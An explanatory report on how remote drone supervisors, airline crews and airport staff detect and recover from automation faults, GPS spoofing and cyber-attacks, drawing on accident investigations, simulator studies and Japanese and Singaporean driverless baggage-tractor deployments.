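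On a runway, by contrast, a crew may have only seconds. Air Force Special Operations Command described the loss of an MQ-9, a large military drone, whose downlink failed during takeoff. Its software was designed to continue a takeoff if the aircraft was moving faster than 50 knots and detected no signal from the ground. But the aircraft was already veering left, and nothing corrected it. It ran off the runway, hit a sign and caught fire. Continuing a takeoff is often safer than braking late, but here the software continued one that was already going wrong.

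Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* describes another MQ-9 that lost its link after landing in Kuwait in 2020, when a different crew tried to launch an aircraft on the same radio frequency. In a shared operation like this, crews have to start informing each other before anything fails.

### Loss of a motor or power

Losing a motor can be minor or immediately dangerous, depending on how many the aircraft has. Langley's drone had eight propellers and could fly with one motor out, though not as well. Its remote pilot had to identify the failure and return the drone to an approved landing site. If that became too dangerous, she could terminate the flight by cutting power to the motors and letting the drone fall, since a fall into an empty field is better than a drift towards people.

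A failing battery gives the supervisor less time. Langley required its drones to be able to land within two minutes, and Revesz and colleagues divide the time like this:

30 s buffer + 43 s cruise + 22 s fast descent + 25 s slow descent = 120 s

At 30 knots, or about 50.6 feet per second, a drone covers about 2,180 feet during the 43-second cruise. Langley also considered how far the wind might push the drone, and rounded the distance to a radius of about 2,200 feet. To meet the requirement, planners need a landing site within that radius of every point on the route.

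The calculation also leaves the supervisor at most 30 seconds to notice the problem, diagnose it, choose a site and send the command, because the drone needs 90 of the 120 seconds to reach a site at the edge of the circle and land. Langley calls this time only a buffer, and a slow response from the software could use up part of it.

If she takes 45 seconds, the drone has only 28 seconds to cruise and can reach sites about 1,420 feet away. That is roughly two-thirds of the original distance, but the circle has less than half the original area, so she may have far fewer sites to choose from. After 73 seconds the drone has no time to cruise and has to come straight down. If she is already helping another aircraft when the battery fails, she could easily use the whole buffer before she looks at the right screen.

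It therefore makes sense to automate the decision. Langley's drones carried a program called Safe2Ditch, which stored possible emergency landing sites and scored them by distance, size, expected reliability and the flight time left. In live flights, a camera checked the chosen site for movement in the last moments of landing. If someone walked across the site, the program lowered its score and could choose another. The supervisor could request the landing with one command and spend her time checking the choice and warning people on the ground.

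Automatic landings still need checking. In November 2025 an Amazon MK30 delivery drone clipped an internet cable after a delivery in Waco, Texas, and then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, recorded in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) that a test of this function nine months earlier ended in a collision that substantially damaged the drone. The FAA is now investigating an Amazon drone that hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*).

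A person with manual control can sometimes save an aircraft that has lost all engine power. In December 2020, both engines of a Tekever AR5, a fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft, stopped while it was circling near Lydd airport in England. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, reported that a pilot on the ground took control and landed it without further incident. The engines probably stopped because of a data error on the aircraft. The pilot could see the aircraft, which was already close to the runway. A supervisor many miles away with a menu of commands would have depended on the software to glide it down, and the software might have been using the same wrong data.

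### Automation that is wrong without an alarm

A supervisor has the least chance of recovering from a fault that the aircraft does not detect. In December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone was 217 feet up on a test flight in Pendleton, Oregon, when its software cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second MK30 lost power in the same way at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty readings from the laser distance sensor (lidar) had made the software register a landing. The previous model had a backup sensor that the MK30 lacked.

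The NTSB gave the probable cause of the accident as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Claims Journal reported that the update had made the aircraft's sensors more vulnerable to rain, but Flying pointed out that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

No supervisor could have saved the first drone, because a fall from 217 feet takes about four seconds. Four minutes might have been enough to land the second, but only if someone had quickly suspected that both drones had the same fault.

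#### Two drones and one crane

Amazon lost another pair of MK30s in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, this time during commercial deliveries. The drones' equipment had not obviously failed. A crane had gone up across their route since the last check for obstacles. The times below come from the NTSB's factual accounts, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025):

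- **6:58:** A ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstacles. The next scan is due around midday.
- **7:30–8:00:** Workers raise a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from the delivery centre.
- **9:49:03:** Data from the first drone stops about 150 feet from the crane.
- **9:56:25:** The second drone leaves the delivery centre.
- **9:58:08:** Contact with the second drone ends about 160 feet beyond the crane.

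The crane operator felt the first impact, stopped work and was investigating when the second drone hit. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

The second drone left the delivery centre more than seven minutes after the first disappeared. It is unclear from the NTSB's accounts what Amazon's supervisors saw during that time or whether anyone tried to stop the departure, so it would be unfair to conclude that a particular person ignored a warning. But keeping the second drone on the ground would have prevented its crash, and doing so did not require knowing about the crane.

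This is a good reason to hold other aircraft before diagnosing the problem. If a drone vanishes from the screen, the supervisor can stop departures on its route and then find out whether it has crashed or only lost its link. Some of these pauses will be unnecessary, but the precaution is worth a few late parcels. Software could impose the pause automatically if the supervisor were busy.

#### When the operator switches off the protection

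Operators can also make a silent fault more dangerous by overriding a safety check. In November 2015, a crew preparing to land a British Army Watchkeeper drone at Boscombe Down in England worried that the wet runway would disrupt the laser altimeter and make the drone abandon the landing. FlightGlobal reported that they first overrode the check that compared height readings, then selected a "master override", which disabled all the automatic triggers for abandoning a landing. The software then wrongly registered that the drone had landed, and the drone crashed. The Ministry of Defence published its findings in *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK006) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016).

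The crew had correctly identified a sensor that might give the aircraft false readings. Their override prevented an unnecessary go-around but also removed the protection they needed if the sensor was wrong in a different way. A narrower override would have been safer. The control station could also have shown them which protections the override would remove.

Supervisors sometimes have to intervene even when the automation is working as designed. When a Langley drone loses GPS, for example, it descends slowly and lands by itself. This is usually sensible, but a strong wind may carry the drone towards the edge of its permitted area. The remote pilot has to work out its position from radar and other independent tracking, and then decide whether to let it land or terminate the flight. False navigation signals make this harder, because the drone may continue to report a normal position.

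### Software that helps with recovery

Software can take over some of the steps, particularly noticing the problem and preparing a response. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested such an assistant at NASA's Ames centre. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. In some sessions, one drone's battery began to drain unusually fast, and in the others, the weather changed and visibility dropped for all four drones.

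The pilots could respond with "plays", prepared sets of actions such as sending drones back to base or giving one drone's remaining route to another. In half the sessions, they had to spot the problem and choose a play by themselves. In the other half, the assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a message whenever the score changed. Once the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected the drones concerned.

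| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to the first action | 77.5 seconds | 43.0 seconds |
| Pilots who acted on the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to the first action | 66.8 seconds | 33.5 seconds |

The average times understate the benefit, because they leave out the pilots who never acted. They are also rough, since the battery averages cover only two pilots without the assistant and five with it. Even 43 seconds would exceed Langley's 30-second buffer, although the two systems were different.

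Dulchinos and colleagues reported no significant difference in the pilots' performance with and without the assistant, but this conclusion seems too cautious for the battery fault. Eight pilots missed that fault without the assistant but acted on it when they had the assistant, and none did the reverse. If the assistant had made no difference, the chance of all eight changes going the same way would be less than 1 percent.

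The comparison favours the assistant, however, because pilots without it had to monitor the batteries and weather themselves. A simple low-battery alarm might have produced much of the same improvement, so a fairer test would compare the assistant with a well-designed alarm.

#### Does the assistant add something else to monitor?

The assistant gave pilots a risk score, a graph of its recent changes and a stream of messages. One pilot complained that an explanation disappeared before there was time to read it, and several wanted the assistant to give its reasons without being asked. Even so, the extra information did not noticeably burden the pilots in these 15-minute sessions. Workload scores were low and almost the same with the assistant (20.9) and without it (22.4).

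The assistant's effect on awareness is less clear. Dulchinos and colleagues suggest that an assistant could draw attention to a new risk but also encourage people to stop checking batteries and visibility themselves. The pilots rated their awareness almost the same with the assistant (27.3 out of 46) as without it (27.4). But most of them had missed a failing battery without the assistant, and people who have not noticed a fault have little reason to give themselves a low score, so these ratings are weak evidence that their awareness was the same.

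Workload fell more clearly in an earlier NASA simulation. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022), pilots rerouted several delivery drones when part of the airspace closed unexpectedly. With automated help, they responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported significantly less workload. They were no better at avoiding the closed area, because nearly all of them already avoided it without help.

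The pandemic kept the pilots out of the laboratory, so they spoke their commands to a researcher who operated the controls. This may have exaggerated the time the software saved, since describing a new route aloud probably takes longer than approving one. Still, the two studies fit together quite well. Software made a large difference when pilots were likely to miss the problem, and mostly saved effort when they already knew about it.

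Neither result shows what would happen if the software recommended the wrong response. In the wildfire study, the researchers scripted the assistant's advice to suit each problem, and nine of the ten pilots followed it both times. The tenth acted before the recommendation arrived. Following the advice would be dangerous if the assistant sent a drone to a landing site full of people. The assistant could also fail to report a fault, and pilots who had come to rely on it might be even less likely to notice the fault than those working without it.

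Checking the advice need not take long. With the assistant, only half the pilots previewed the first play before carrying it out. Those with reported times took about 7.5 seconds on average from preview to command, a quarter of Langley's buffer. A supervisor would usually have time for that if the preview showed the one or two things most likely to be wrong, such as the landing site and the battery needed to reach it.

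## Recognising and recovering from a cyber-attack in flight

Checking a landing site on a preview works only if the aircraft is where the map shows it. After a cyber-attack, several instruments may give matching but wrong readings because they all depend on the same false signal. The attack may also affect every aircraft in the area, and equipment can keep giving false readings after the attack ends.

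Interference with satellite navigation can cause all three problems, and airline crews often encounter it. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, reports about 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024. With few exceptions, states do the spoofing as part of regional conflicts. The workgroup found no case of anyone targeting a particular civilian aircraft, so most of these crews were not the intended targets.

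*Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* (Careen, 2026), a presentation for the airline association IATA, reported that losses of the GPS signal had risen by 60 percent since 2023. Noëth (2026) reported in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* that suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby on 9 November 2026.

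Nobody has a complete count of GPS interference events. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* gives an ICAO figure of 36,253 for the 21 months from January 2023 to September 2024, which is lower than OPSGROUP's estimate for a single month. OPSGROUP used the positions that aircraft broadcast, so its estimate doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. Crews told the workgroup that they see spoofing so often that they no longer report it.

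### How one false signal spreads through an aircraft

Jamming is usually easier to recognise than spoofing, because the crew gets a message that GPS has failed. With spoofing, the receiver still reports a position, and the crew has to notice that it is wrong.

GPS spoofing is sometimes easy to recognise. In Business Aviation Insider's *Pilot, OEM Share Best Practices to Fight GPS Spoofing Attacks*, business-jet captain Daniel Galvin said his aircraft's reported position had jumped by anything from 50 to several hundred miles. He worries more about a shift of half a mile followed by another half mile ten minutes later. A busy crew could miss both, and a mile is a large error on an approach to land.

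A crew may not be able to detect a false GPS position by comparing it with the aircraft's other sources of position. The navigation computer combines these sources, but it may favour GPS because it appears to be the most accurate, and reject correct signals from ground beacons because they seem to come from too far away. Inertial systems, which work out position from the aircraft's own movements, used to be independent of GPS, but many built since about 2010 use GPS to correct themselves, so a false signal can make them wrong too.

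The autopilot steers by the computed position, so the first sign of trouble may be a turn that nobody ordered. Controllers told OPSGROUP that crews leaving affected airports were often off course without knowing it. Several crews reported that they had almost landed on the wrong parallel runway because their map display had shifted.

GPS also sets the aircraft's clock, so spoofing may change it to a date in the past or well into the future. Text messages between pilots and controllers carry a time stamp from that clock, and some ground systems reject messages with a time stamp that is too old or in the future. The crew then has to go back to voice radio, which takes up more of the controller's time.

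The terrain warnings cause the most concern. The newer part of the warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground. If the height is false, it may sound "pull up" warnings at cruising altitude and continue until landing. An older part measures the distance to the ground by radio and still works. OPSGROUP fears that after enough false warnings, crews will react too slowly to a real one.

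| What goes wrong | What the crew sees or hears | What they can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A jump, a slow drift or an unexpected turn | Ground beacons, a self-contained inertial system, the controller's radar |
| Clock | Wrong time or date, or two clocks that differ | A wristwatch |
| Terrain warnings | "Pull up" with no high ground nearby | Height measured by radio, charts, the view outside |
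| Datalink | Failed text messages and position reports | Voice radio |

### Before, during and after the affected area

OPSGROUP suggests that crews prepare about 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before the area where they expect interference. They check a live map of spoofing, set a wristwatch to a reliable clock, and agree how they will respond to terrain warnings. They also discuss what they would do if an engine failed while navigation was unreliable. They may decline a shortcut offered by the controller to stay on a route with ground beacons.

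The crew then stops the navigation computer from using GPS and sets the aircraft's clock to run by itself. The GPS receiver continues to feed other equipment, including the terrain warnings, but many pilots believe that the first step turns the receiver off. A crew that believed this could mistake a false "pull up" warning for a real one because they would assume GPS was no longer involved.

When spoofing begins, the crew's first priority is to fly the aircraft. They can select a fixed heading, which stops the autopilot from following a false position while they work out what is wrong. They note the time from a wristwatch and confirm which sources the navigation computer is using. They tell the controller, who can warn other crews and provide headings if needed. If company procedures allow it, they silence the map-based terrain warnings at cruising altitude, but they must still obey the radio-based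 warnings at once.

Recovery begins only when the crew is sure the spoofing has stopped. OPSGROUP suggests waiting through a period of normal readings, such as ten minutes, before restoring the settings, in case the aircraft is about to enter another affected area. It also advises crews to set their reminders to do this for a point on the route instead of a time, since the clock may be wrong.

A GPS receiver may not have recovered from spoofing even if its readings look normal. It can keep false satellite data in its memory and start using them an hour or more later, when different satellites come into view. In August 2024, a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark encountered spoofing early on, and its tracked position remained erratic for the rest of the journey. OPSGROUP thinks stored false data could explain this. It therefore advises crews to avoid approaches that rely on GPS unless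 they are certain that everything works, and to record the encounter so that engineers fully reset the receiver after landing.

Simon Innocent of Honeywell, which makes navigation equipment, told Business Aviation Insider that older receivers can stay stuck until someone restarts them, but that the company does not see this with modern ones. Both accounts may be right about different receivers. Crews seldom know which kind of memory their receiver has, so the rule at Galvin's company is more sensible. Its crews use other navigation aids until they can confirm that the aircraft's systems are free of false data.

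These steps come from crews' experience and manufacturers' advice, not from trials comparing crews who follow them with crews who don't. They also rely on ground beacons remaining available. In June 2025 EASA and IATA published a joint plan that included keeping a minimum network of these beacons. Careen called for the same in 2026, and for better information about where interference is happening.

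*GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, found that the FAA does not continuously monitor for jamming that affects aviation communications. Without that monitoring, the first warning may be a pilot's radio call. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November, adds that such attacks have delayed flights and put safety at airports at risk.

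### When several crews need help together

One air traffic centre gave OPSGROUP its records for the first seven months of 2024. Controllers there filed 2,021 reports of jamming or spoofing, nearly ten a day. In 382 cases the aircraft could no longer navigate by itself and the controller had to give it headings. Another 36 reports mentioned terrain warnings, and eight described aircraft that climbed without clearance. Crews are right to ask for headings, but this passes the work to a controller who may receive several such requests at once.

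GPS jamming preceded a fatal accident in New Mexico in May 2026. The jamming came from a military exercise that pilots had been able to read about in advance, but its effect in the cockpit was much the same as an attack's. According to the investigators' preliminary report, summarised in *NTSB: GPS Jamming Active Before C90 Accident* (Ryan, 2026), a controller told an air ambulance crew at midnight that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot replied that the aircraft had lost GPS and needed a heading. Three other aircraft reported the same loss, and one needed extra help to identify a ground beacon.

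The controller provided headings and had the military stop jamming. About eight minutes after the first report, the crew said they could see their destination, Ruidoso, and would continue visually. Controllers then allowed the jamming to resume, according to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). The aircraft hit a mountain at about 9,950 feet, and all four people on board died.

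The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. John Cox, a former airline pilot, told ABC News that losing GPS should not by itself lead to the loss of an aircraft, and the crew had other ways to navigate. The accident is still a reason not to treat the view from the cockpit as a complete remedy, because the crew could see the town at night and this did not keep them clear of the mountain.

### What airline pilots did with false warnings

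Researchers can use simulators to study what a crew believes at each moment, which records of real encounters seldom show. Simulators also let researchers try attacks that crews have not met in service.

*A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 30 Airbus A320 pilots flew a half-hour route four times. The first flight was for practice, and each of the others included one kind of false information: warnings about aircraft that did not exist, a terrain alarm shortly before landing, or landing guidance that led too far along the runway.

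| False information | Immediate reaction | Later response | Pilots who felt less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain alarm | 20 climbed away, 10 landed | 12 switched the system off | 14 |
| Nearby aircraft | 29 obeyed the instructions to climb or descend | 15 reduced the system to advisory alerts, 11 switched it off | 28 |
| Landing guidance | 26 abandoned the approach, 4 landed | Most landed by another method | 19 |

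Pilots reacted to the terrain alarm quickly and in much the same way, because they had practised a fixed response. The alarm startled some, but most soon decided it was false. Several who landed despite the alarm said they could because the weather was good and they knew where they were.

The false traffic was much harder to handle. Pilots have to follow the collision-avoidance system's instructions within seconds, and they had no checklist for a system that kept reporting aircraft that weren't there. Those who switched it to give only advisory alerts did so after following four or five instructions on average. Two returned to their departure airport. Each unnecessary climb or descent could have brought them close to a real aircraft while they were losing trust in the equipment that would warn them about it.

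The false landing guidance set off no alarm. Pilots who abandoned the approach began to climb at an average height of 930 feet, about a minute before they would have landed. Many noticed the problem when they saw the lights beside the runway, which show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. In fog, they might have seen the lights too late.

All 30 pilots handled the flights without a major incident. But they flew alone, on a desktop simulator, and 26 of them said this limited them to some degree. A second pilot might have caught errors sooner. On the other hand, the volunteers knew the study was about cyber-attacks, so they were probably quicker than an ordinary crew to suspect that a warning was false.

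#### Pilots who did not expect an attack

Researchers in Germany avoided forewarning pilots by giving them a false reason for the experiment. In 2018 they reported seven trials, all in a full A320 simulator on a flight from Munich to Hanover. In most of them, an airline captain flew with a staff member who played the co-pilot.

The results varied with the check available to the crew. Six of the seven crews accepted a false update about the aircraft's load distribution, so the nose began to rise too early during takeoff. Pilots said afterwards that they would have questioned such a large change on a real flight. Both crews who received a false route update rejected it. When the researchers altered the stored approach to Hanover, five of six crews found the error by comparing their height with the approach chart. The sixth skipped the comparison and abandoned the landing at the minimum height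 when no runway appeared.

In two trials the flight management computer froze for three minutes. Both crews noticed at once and followed the procedure for a failed computer. Neither suspected an attack, but this made no difference because the aircraft was still controllable and the basic navigation instruments worked. Identifying the cause matters when it changes which instruments the crew should trust. For example, a crew that blames a false position on a single faulty receiver may switch to a second receiver that is just as wrong.

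The review *Examining Pilot Response to Cybersecurity Events on the Flight Deck* divides the problem into susceptibility, detection and response. Susceptibility includes whether pilots think an attack could happen to them. The German trials suggest why this matters, because pilots often noticed that something was wrong but did not consider that someone might have caused it.

Gontar, Homans and Rostalski (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, compared pilots under attack with pilots on normal flights. Those under attack reported a heavier workload and less trust in the system. Smith and colleagues, summarising the experiment, wrote that pilots under attack also monitored less well, and that a warning could reduce this effect.

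#### Student pilots and false GPS data

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Seven were beginners, 14 had a private licence or an instrument rating, and nine had a commercial licence or taught others. Each flew three scenarios in a simulated Cessna 172:

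- On a flight to Fort Myers, false distances and a false course led towards the wrong airport.
- On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, a false course led towards the wrong parallel runway and the speed display read too high.
- After takeoff from Daytona Beach, the displayed airspeed fell to zero.

Beginners took an average of 52 seconds to respond, the middle group 47 and the most experienced group 42. All the students seemed to assume at first that an instrument or radio had failed. The more experienced students were more likely to call a controller when unsure, although the experiment had no controller to answer them. Calling is a good response because it can help even if the pilot has the wrong explanation.

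An observer with a stopwatch estimated that the students spent 71 percent of the time looking at the main flight display and a few related figures. In the first scenario, the moving map still showed the true position because the simulator could not falsify it, so students could have noticed the error by glancing at the map. Students who concentrated on the main display tended to respond later, but the relationship was weak, explaining less than 4 percent of the variation. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

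The test used by Durieux and colleagues does not support their claim that experience had a highly significant effect on response times. Its result (F = 221.90, against a threshold of 7.71) is almost exactly what you get by comparing the group numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times, which would look significant almost regardless of what the students did. The threshold for comparing three groups totalling 30 students would be about 3.35. Experience may well have saved ten seconds, but the published figures do not establish it.

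The second and third scenarios have another weakness. A real Cessna measures airspeed from air pressure, not GPS, so a pilot who saw the reading fall to zero would be right to suspect a blocked sensor. The researchers counted students as failing if they blamed the airspeed indicator, started the wrong procedure and ignored other instruments that were correct. These students were wrong to ignore the other instruments, but they had good reason to blame the indicator. The first scenario is therefore the best evidence on GPS spoofing.

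### Asking a supervisor where the drone is

Most people in these experiments had to discover the attack by themselves. Mary Cummings and her colleagues at Duke University tried giving drone operators a specific way to look for one. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), the operator helps the software by working out the drone's location from its camera feed. If the map puts the drone above a river bend but the camera shows a car park, the operator has good reason to think the position is false.

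People are good at recognising a place, such as a road junction, from an odd angle, and the camera picture does not come from the navigation signal. Zhu and colleagues built a test system, ran an experiment with it, and concluded that people and software could usefully share the work of detecting attacks.

An operator cannot constantly check the position of every drone in a fleet, so someone has to decide when to ask for a check. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues treated this problem as a game between a drone's operator and an attacker who tries to remain unnoticed. They ran experiments to learn how operators locate a drone, then designed protocols in which the operator confirms its position from time to time.

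Each confirmation takes attention from other work. If it takes 20 seconds and each drone needs one every ten minutes, a supervisor with three drones would spend 10 percent of her time on confirmations, one with ten drones would spend a third, and one with 30 would have no time for anything else. She could save time by checking only when another clue raises suspicion, such as an unexplained change in the wind reading, but this would give a slow, subtle deception longer to work.

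The method also needs a live camera and a recognisable landscape. It would not help Wing's pilots, who have no live pictures from their drones, and it would be much less useful over a forest at night.

### False trust and false alarms

A supervisor can accept a false signal as real (false trust) or treat a sound system as if someone had tampered with it (a false alarm). A detection method therefore needs separate scores for the misled aircraft it catches (hits) and for its false alarms. An operator who declared every drone hijacked would catch all the misled ones, but the declarations would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish misled drones from sound ones.

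How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a supervisor recognises 90 percent of misled aircraft and wrongly suspects 5 percent of sound ones. If two aircraft in every 1,000 are misled, she will catch about two and wrongly suspect about 50, so only about one suspicion in 29 will be correct. Near an armed conflict where 300 in 1,000 are misled, she will catch 270 and wrongly suspect 35, so almost nine suspicions in ten will be correct. She should therefore be much readier to distrust GPS near the conflict, and a current map of interference is useful because it shows her where attacks are common.

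The consequences of each mistake also matter. Smith and colleagues calculated that abandoning a landing in a Boeing 737 uses about 127 kilograms more fuel than completing it, and a second approach about 230 kilograms more. Ignoring a real terrain warning can kill everyone on board. It therefore makes sense to obey the first terrain alarm, even if it may be false, and investigate from a safe height, as two-thirds of the pilots in effect did.

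By the fifth false traffic warning, obeying the system carries risks of its own, and one pilot compared the system to crying wolf. Switching it off ends the distraction but removes protection against real aircraft. The 15 pilots who left it on advisory alerts found a better compromise, since they no longer had to follow its instructions but would still get alerts about nearby traffic.

Independent evidence makes people less likely to trust a convincing but false signal or reject a suspicious but sound one. Two sources are independent if the same interference is unlikely to affect both. The pilots in Smith's experiment used independent evidence well when they noted that controllers could not see the supposed aircraft.

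A handheld GPS unit is a weaker check on the aircraft's position than it looks, because it uses the same satellites as the aircraft. If the two disagree, something is probably wrong, but if they agree, both may be using a false signal. Galvin's crews keep handheld units in the cockpit, and theirs stayed accurate while the aircraft's reported position jumped, though he does not know why.

The best alternative also depends on the attack. After the false landing guidance, nine of Smith's pilots switched to a GPS-based approach, which was sensible because only the ground-based guidance was false. The same choice could have been wrong near Cyprus, where OPSGROUP recorded more flights affected by GPS spoofing than anywhere else. Pilots are therefore safer checking what a backup depends on than following a fixed rule such as "use the backup".

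### From the cockpit to the ground station

Most of the airline guidance suits ground supervisors well. They can study a map of interference before takeoff, decide in advance which readings to distrust, and report problems to controllers early. The checks are harder for them to apply.

A supervisor cannot see out of the aircraft or feel it turn. Her map usually shows the position that the aircraft reports, so an aircraft following a false GPS signal may appear to be exactly on its route. She therefore needs at least one position that does not come from the aircraft's GPS, such as one from radar. Langley's separate tracking display includes radar, but it also shows positions that aircraft broadcast, which spoofing can make false. The display should label each position as radar or broadcast.

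Controllers can rescue an airliner by giving it headings because they can track it on radar. A delivery drone at 200 feet may be too low or too small for that radar to follow. Its supervisor could therefore lose her main source of outside help in the situation where airline crews rely on it most.

Supervisors on the ground have some advantages. Their own clocks remain correct, so a wrong time in an aircraft's data can reveal the attack. They can also compare several aircraft. If one drone's position jumps, a broken receiver is a likely explanation, but if five jump within a minute, interference is much more likely. A cockpit crew would have to infer this from what it heard on the radio. Supervisors who share an area have to see each other's alerts for the comparison to work.

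Interference can also undermine the stored plans that remote operations depend on. If a drone loses its command link while its position reading is false, it may fly its lost-link route in the wrong place, and nobody can correct it. A plan for this situation should not rely on GPS alone. Wisk's tests of landing without GPS address part of the problem.

If the link still works, the supervisor must choose a command that does not depend on the false information. The seemingly safe command "return to base" may send a drone with a false position in the wrong direction. Flying a fixed heading usually relies on other sensors, so it could take an aircraft away from danger for a short time, as it does for an airline crew. Landing at once requires less navigation but may put a drone down on a road. Whenever the control station detects interference, it could mark the commands that rely on GPS.

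The supervisor would also have to decide quickly. The most experienced students in Florida, who had one aircraft to look after, took 42 seconds to respond. In that time, an air taxi flying at 100 knots would cover about 1.2 nautical miles. A supervisor looking after three air taxis might also not be looking at the right one.

The lingering effects also make handoffs riskier. An aircraft that flew through spoofing two hours ago may look healthy to the supervisor who takes it over, and its receiver may then fail during the approach. An airline crew would remember the encounter, but with supervisors on the ground, the warning has to stay attached to the aircraft through every handoff until an engineer has reset the receiver.

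## Automated ground operations and the return to manual work

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a driverless vehicle at an airport can stop and wait for help, so most faults are less dangerous. But a stopped vehicle may block a road that fuel trucks, buses and fire engines need, so someone has to notice it, go out and move it. If the system that all the vehicles depend on fails, people have to do the whole job by hand.

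### Driverless tractors in Tokyo

Driverless tractors that pull carts of cargo or baggage entered regular service at Tokyo's Haneda and Narita airports in December 2025, Japan's transport ministry announced. The airline ANA has six at Haneda, which take cargo about 1.5 kilometres between a shed and three aircraft stands. Japan Airlines has one at Haneda and one at Narita, where it carries golf bags and other long luggage.

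According to ANA's presentation to the ministry (2026), a cargo worker used to couple the containers to a tractor, drive to the aircraft, help load or unload, and drive back, a round trip of about half an hour. The worker now stays at the shed to couple and uncouple containers. The trip needs only a remote command and someone to monitor it, and colleagues who still drive other tractors do the loading at the aircraft.

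Japan's transport ministry (2024) set out who is responsible for automated airport vehicles. An operation chief checks that the monitoring equipment works, ends automatic driving if it does not, and reports accidents to the airport. Remote monitors may help watch the vehicles. An on-site responder goes to any vehicle in trouble.

If a tractor's sensors detect a badly parked fuel truck on a service road, for example, the tractor stops. The chief sees this on a screen and tells the airport if the tractor is disrupting traffic. If the truck stays where it is, the responder goes out, gets into the tractor and drives it away. If the tractor will not move, the chief can order a tow truck. If the tractor loses communication, it should stop by itself somewhere safe, and the responder goes out to it in the same way.

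The chief has to decide whether a tractor should pull aside for a fire engine. A tractor that stops at a junction or in a narrow lane may delay the fire engine, so the operator has to mark in advance the places where tractors must not stop. A remote monitor has to watch the tractor constantly on roads that departing aircraft cross as they push back from their stands.

#### How often the tractors need help

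ANA has published results from three periods, the last two of which overlap in December 2025:

| Period at Haneda | One-way runs | Completed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024, trial | 166 | 70% |
| October–December 2025 | 1,044 | 99.1% |
| December 2025–May 2026 | 1,791 | 97.8% |

In the trial, ANA and the tractor's maker, Toyota Industries (2024), counted 49 runs that a person had to finish by hand. In most of them, the tractor had stopped for an obstacle, usually a parked vehicle or loading equipment, although its sensors had probably also mistaken raindrops for obstacles. The tractor's top speed was 15 kilometres an hour, and about five vehicles regularly queued behind it on single-lane stretches.

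ANA and Japan Airlines (2026) reported to the ministry that people took over from the automated tractors 47 times during the latest period. The reported counts give a completion rate of 97.4 percent, slightly below ANA's figure. After these stops, nearby ramp staff, who load and service aircraft, drove the tractors on. ANA attributes every stop to other vehicles or equipment blocking the way, and none to a malfunction. In one case, an airport bus ran a red light.

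Staff have to go out whether or not the tractor is at fault. With runs of about seven minutes, the tractors needed someone once every 4.4 hours of driving. ANA plans to have ten tractors. If all ten were driving at once and needed help at the same rate, someone would have to go out about every 27 minutes.

This gives supervisors and responders far more practice than most drone supervisors get. It also means the number of people near the route may limit the fleet before the number at the screens does.

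Japan has not set the number of tractors one person may supervise. The transport ministry's draft approval checklist calls for at least two people if the chief watches several vehicles and is also the on-site responder, because one person cannot watch the screens while driving across the airport. If other people respond, the checklist sets no minimum. It also sets no time limit for reaching a stopped vehicle, but the airport has to check that the likely time is reasonable.

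The two airlines want to share remote monitors and responders where their routes overlap. Sharing them would require fewer staff on an ordinary day, but after a network failure both fleets could need the same few people at once.

Ordinary measures can prevent some stops. ANA expects that deep puddles, oncoming vehicles wider than their lane, and weeds growing over a planned route could stop its tractors at Narita, and its remedies include regular weeding.

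### Changi's remote operators

Changi Airport in Singapore began using driverless baggage tractors in January 2026, after nearly a year of trials and more than 5,000 test trips, according to ACI Asia-Pacific's *Changi Airport rolls out autonomous tractors* (2026). The first two tractors run between Terminals 1 and 4, and staff watch them from a control centre.

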